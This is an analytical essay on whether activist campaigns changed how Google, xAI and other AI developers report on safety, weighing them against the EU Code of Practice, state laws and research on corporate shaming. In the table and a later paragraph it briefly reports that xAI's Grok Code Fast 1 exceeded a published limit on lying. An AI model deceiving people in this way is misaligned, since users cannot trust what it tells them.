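A company that wants to answer its critics can disclose a fact, publish an overdue document, make a lasting change to its practices, or withhold or alter a model. A spokesperson can disclose a fact in an afternoon, but a company that withholds a model may lose customers to a competitor. A lasting change in practice helps campaigners more than one late document because it also covers models that nobody has complained about yet.

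The table lists the changes that followed each accusation, whether or not the accusation caused them. A dash means there is no public sign of such a change.

| Accusation | Disclosed a fact | Published a late document | Changed a lasting practice | Held back or altered a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories had no finished framework (February 2025) | — | Only xAI, in August | — | — |
| xAI's framework was late and Grok 4 had no model card | UK AISI's test of Grok 4, which xAI deleted within two days | Framework and model card | A model card for at least one later model | Grok 4 began refusing questions about sarin |
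| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit on lying | — | — | Removed the limit in June 2026 | Perhaps: a later model scored just under the limit |
| Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late | Named its testers | Model cards and technical report | Usually publishes model cards by launch | — |
| Google did not publish new tests for Deep Think | Said it had run extra tests | — | Loosened its rule on retesting | — |
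| OpenAI left out safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | — | — | — | — |

Grok 4's refusals are the only clear change to a model, but they began before Zach Stein-Perlman published his finding, so his article can't have caused them. Google has since held back some models, including Argon and Carbon, because of concerns about their safety. It first gave those two only to selected security organisations. PauseAI had asked Google for better reporting, not for a delay.

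### Four questions about cause

A change that follows a protest may have nothing to do with it. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Did the change follow the pressure closely?
2. Had the company already promised it?
3. Did companies that nobody had targeted make the same change?
4. What reason does the company give?

The answers can only make a cause more or less likely, since the companies have not published the discussions behind these decisions.

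### Google's naming of its testers

The timing strongly suggests that the letter influenced Google. The company did not answer Fortune's question about government testing in April 2025, and PauseAI noted that none of its reports between April and June named the outside testers. Google then named them on the day the letter came out.

Google had not promised to name anyone, and there is no sign that it had planned to release the names that summer. It is also not clear that the rest of the industry was becoming more open about testing. A week earlier, xAI had removed UK AISI's name from its model card for Grok 4, though one company is a very small comparison group.

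Google did not say why it answered when it did. It told TIME it was already keeping its commitments, so it presented the names as evidence of good conduct rather than a concession.

Google named the testers in response to a reporter, which is the main rival explanation for the disclosure. But the reporter's magazine, TIME, was writing about the letter, and Fortune had asked without a letter to report on and been unsuccessful. Google could also answer more easily by August, because the institute had tested the model by then. Still, Google probably would not have named the testers that day without the letter, though it might have done so later anyway. It named the same three companies in December 2025 and again when it described the testing of Gemini 3. The letter may have started that habit, or Google may have seen no point in hiding names that TIME had printed.

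### xAI's August 2025 framework

xAI published its finished framework 14 weeks after The Midas Project pointed out the missed deadline and about five weeks after Fortune reported that Grok 4 had no model card. Those intervals are consistent with a company responding to criticism, but also with one finishing a late document at its own pace.

The earlier promise matters much more here than in Google's case. xAI had already promised in its February draft to publish an updated version, so the campaign could have affected when the framework appeared, and perhaps whether it appeared at all, but it did not give xAI the idea.

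Other companies' behaviour suggests that a bad grade was not enough. Mistral and the other original signatories that had nothing to show in February were still missing from METR's list in December. But unlike them, xAI had a draft to finish, and it then faced months of individual criticism in the press.

xAI mentioned neither The Midas Project nor the Seoul commitments in the August framework. It wrote that it aimed to keep the public informed about its risk policies, and listed things it "may publish", such as reviews of whether it was following the framework and surveys of what its employees expected from AI. This tells us almost nothing about why the document appeared in August.

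If the campaign did speed up the framework, the safety gain was modest. Stein-Perlman wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework achieved very little risk reduction, and later added that xAI had not replied to his criticism.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Three weeks before the framework came out, xAI announced that it would sign part of a European code that requires one. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Companies that sign get more legal certainty, while those that decline have to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission lists Google as a signatory of the whole Code and xAI as a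 signatory of the safety chapter only.

Given the dates, the Code could plausibly explain the changes in what developers did, as could the campaigns. The Commission published it in July 2025, within weeks of PauseAI's protest. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules applied to new models released from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August, one day before the rules took effect.

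The safety chapter, published as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also covers much of what campaigners wanted. A signatory must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office access to it. It must also prepare a risk report for each covered model before putting the model on the European market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless the company has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

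However, these reports go to the regulator. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code therefore gives Google a strong reason to have its safety results ready at launch, but a weaker reason to publish them. Once the company has done the work for the AI Office, a model card takes little extra work. This is probably the best single explanation for Google's prompter reporting. The protest may have contributed, since it came a month before the Deep Think card, but the public record isn't enough to separate its effect from the Code's.

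The Code explains xAI's August framework less well than the dates suggest. A company writing for the AI Office would presumably have followed the Code's list of dangers, which METR gives as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (using AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour). xAI organised its framework around malicious use and loss of control, did not treat harmful manipulation as a separate risk, and never mentioned the Code. The document looks like a revision of the February draft, though the Code may have given xAI a reason to finish it that month. The Code's influence is much clearer in June 2026, when xAI cited it in a footnote as the source of its terminology.

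Signing the Code did not guarantee a public framework either. Mistral signed all of it and was still missing from METR's list that December. It may have sent a framework to the AI Office privately, or had no model that the safety chapter covered. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement everything.

The Code is a poor explanation for why Google named its testers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been on the market for months when the Code's rules began to apply to new models, and the Code did not require Google to give the names to a magazine.

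### State law, reporters, staff and competitors

California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, so the law can't explain what Google and xAI did in August. It does explain some later documents, including the framework that xAI renamed in December. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published separate frameworks to meet their obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's term "systemic risk". No company has said that a campaign was the reason for one of its documents.

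New York's RAISE Act, another law of this kind, takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California does and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes "a complex coevolution between governments and companies", in which each side borrows from the other.

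There is little sign so far that the campaigns influenced companies indirectly by helping to bring about new laws, as PauseAI hoped. The California Assembly names three sponsors of SB 53, all advocacy groups: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Neither PauseAI nor The Midas Project is among them.

Google published its first model card long before PauseAI's protest, so reporters are more likely than campaigners to have prompted it. The reporters' influence is also uncertain, because Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had always meant to publish a card when the model left its experimental stage. Press questions may have led Google to publish the card sooner.

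Staff may have pushed for some of these changes in private, but there is no public evidence that they did at Google or xAI. In its August framework, xAI promised that employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously and without retaliation, which might make it easier for them to push for changes in future.

Competition can encourage companies to keep promises or to break them. A company whose rivals all publish model cards looks careless without one, which may have influenced xAI. But costly promises are hard to keep when rivals have not made them. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that safety policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. If they are right, campaigns should find it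 easier to get a company to publish a document than to accept a delay, which fits the table above.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, which allows a rough comparison between companies. Google, the target of the largest campaign, stayed at C, and xAI fell from D to F. Only Meta improved, from D to D+, though it had attracted less attention from campaigners and does not appear on the Commission's list of Code signatories. If campaigns had a large effect on overall conduct, their main targets should have done better. But the grades also cover matters unrelated to the Seoul pledge, such as harm to current users and military work, so safety reporting could have improved without raising a company's grade.

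### What research on other companies finds

For decades, researchers have studied how shaming affects companies, mostly in disputes over labour, the environment and discrimination. Soule (2021) concluded in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* that they do. Soule's evidence includes a 4.7% fall in sales after campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s and a 2007 study of share prices co-written with Brayden King.

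King and Soule examined 342 protests against listed American companies, using reports in the New York Times from 1962 to 1990. They used 239 earlier trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. For each day from twenty days before the protest to five days after it, they subtracted the return predicted by this estimate from the actual return, and they added up the differences. They included the days before the protest because news of a protest often gets out early.

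On average, the shares did about 1% worse than expected. This shortfall shrank to 0.4% when the researchers left out protests that coincided with other major company news. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further loss of about a tenth of a percentage point. Protests about labour and consumer issues hurt share prices the most, but the number of protesters made no clear difference. Companies that had already received a lot of news coverage lost less, perhaps because investors knew more about them.

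By these standards, PauseAI's protest was unlikely to worry Google's shareholders, because it was not about workers or consumers and Google is one of the most reported-on companies in the world. xAI had no publicly traded shares until SpaceX listed in June 2026. The study also measured only what investors did, so it does not show whether the companies changed their conduct.

*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) compared 221 companies that were boycotted between 1990 and 2005 with 221 similar companies that were not. It counted press releases about good works, such as charity and environmental programmes, in the six months before and after each boycott began. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.4 among the boycotted companies and fell slightly among the others. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such press releases, and companies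 with better reputations responded more.

None of the press releases that companies issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King argue that companies use such releases to dilute bad publicity without giving their critics credit. The reasons companies give are therefore weak evidence of why they acted, since a company that had yielded to a campaign would have good reason not to admit it. Google's December 2025 post about its partnership with UK AISI, which named its testers but did not mention the letter, would fit this pattern. The finding is also a warning to campaigners, because a company can respond to pressure with better publicity and leave the disputed practice unchanged.

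Boycotts sometimes win concessions. King found in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism* that they were more likely to succeed when they got a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation and sales were already suffering. AI developers meet only some of these conditions. The accusations against Google got national coverage for a day or two, and xAI's reputation for safety was already poor. But demand for AI has been growing quickly. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in spring 2026, and none of the campaigns took away enough customers for a developer to notice.

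The best evidence that shaming can change conduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) isolated the effect of the publicity by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, which were otherwise much alike. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that violations fell 73% at other companies within about three miles.

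This result is a problem for anyone who uses untargeted companies as a comparison. If shaming one company also puts pressure on others, the campaign could still have caused a change seen across the whole industry. For example, PauseAI's protest might have made OpenAI more careful, although there is no evidence that it did.

Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave workers something to bargain with. AI researchers are hard to replace and might have similar power without a union. Otherwise the cases differ greatly, because the safety agency had inspectors, binding rules and official findings, while the Seoul campaigners had only a voluntary text and whatever the companies chose to publish. The campaigns against OpenAI under SB 53 are closer to Johnson's case, because the law is binding and the attorney general can investigate.

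### Whether shaming discourages promises

Companies that never signed the pledge at the Seoul summit cannot break it, so campaigns that rely on it put the most pressure on the companies that did sign. If executives notice this, they may promise less next time or write policies too vague to break.

There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies with a reputation for social responsibility were more likely to face boycotts, partly because bad behaviour stands out more against a good image. PauseAI's choice of Google fits that finding, though PauseAI said it chose the company because it was close by. The best example of the second part is xAI's numerical limit on lying. A watchdog caught the company exceeding the limit, and ten months after first publishing it, xAI had a framework with no numbers.

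But policies were vague before anyone campaigned over them. A critic of Google's first framework, published in May 2024, complained that it often used the word "aim" but never "commit" (*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*). xAI also had other reasons to rewrite its policy in 2026, when it was adopting the EU's terminology. It had kept the limit through one revision after the criticism. Anthropic blamed its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, and keeping that promise would have been just as expensive without any watchdogs.

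Companies also kept making new promises despite the criticism. xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice two weeks after Fortune reported the missing model card, and Google signed the whole Code. The legal benefits of signing presumably outweighed any fear of future campaigns.

Campaigners can also reply that a promise means little if nobody may complain when a company breaks it. The signatories got favourable publicity at Seoul, and a company that worked to keep its word would be at a disadvantage if its rivals could break theirs without consequence. This is a good answer to the claim that campaigners should leave voluntary pledges alone, but companies would still be tempted to word their commitments vaguely. SB 53 doesn't remove that temptation, because companies still write their own frameworks.

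Watchdogs can reduce the disadvantage of making a pledge by also grading companies that made none. The Future of Life Institute does this, and in July 2026 it gave an F to DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments.
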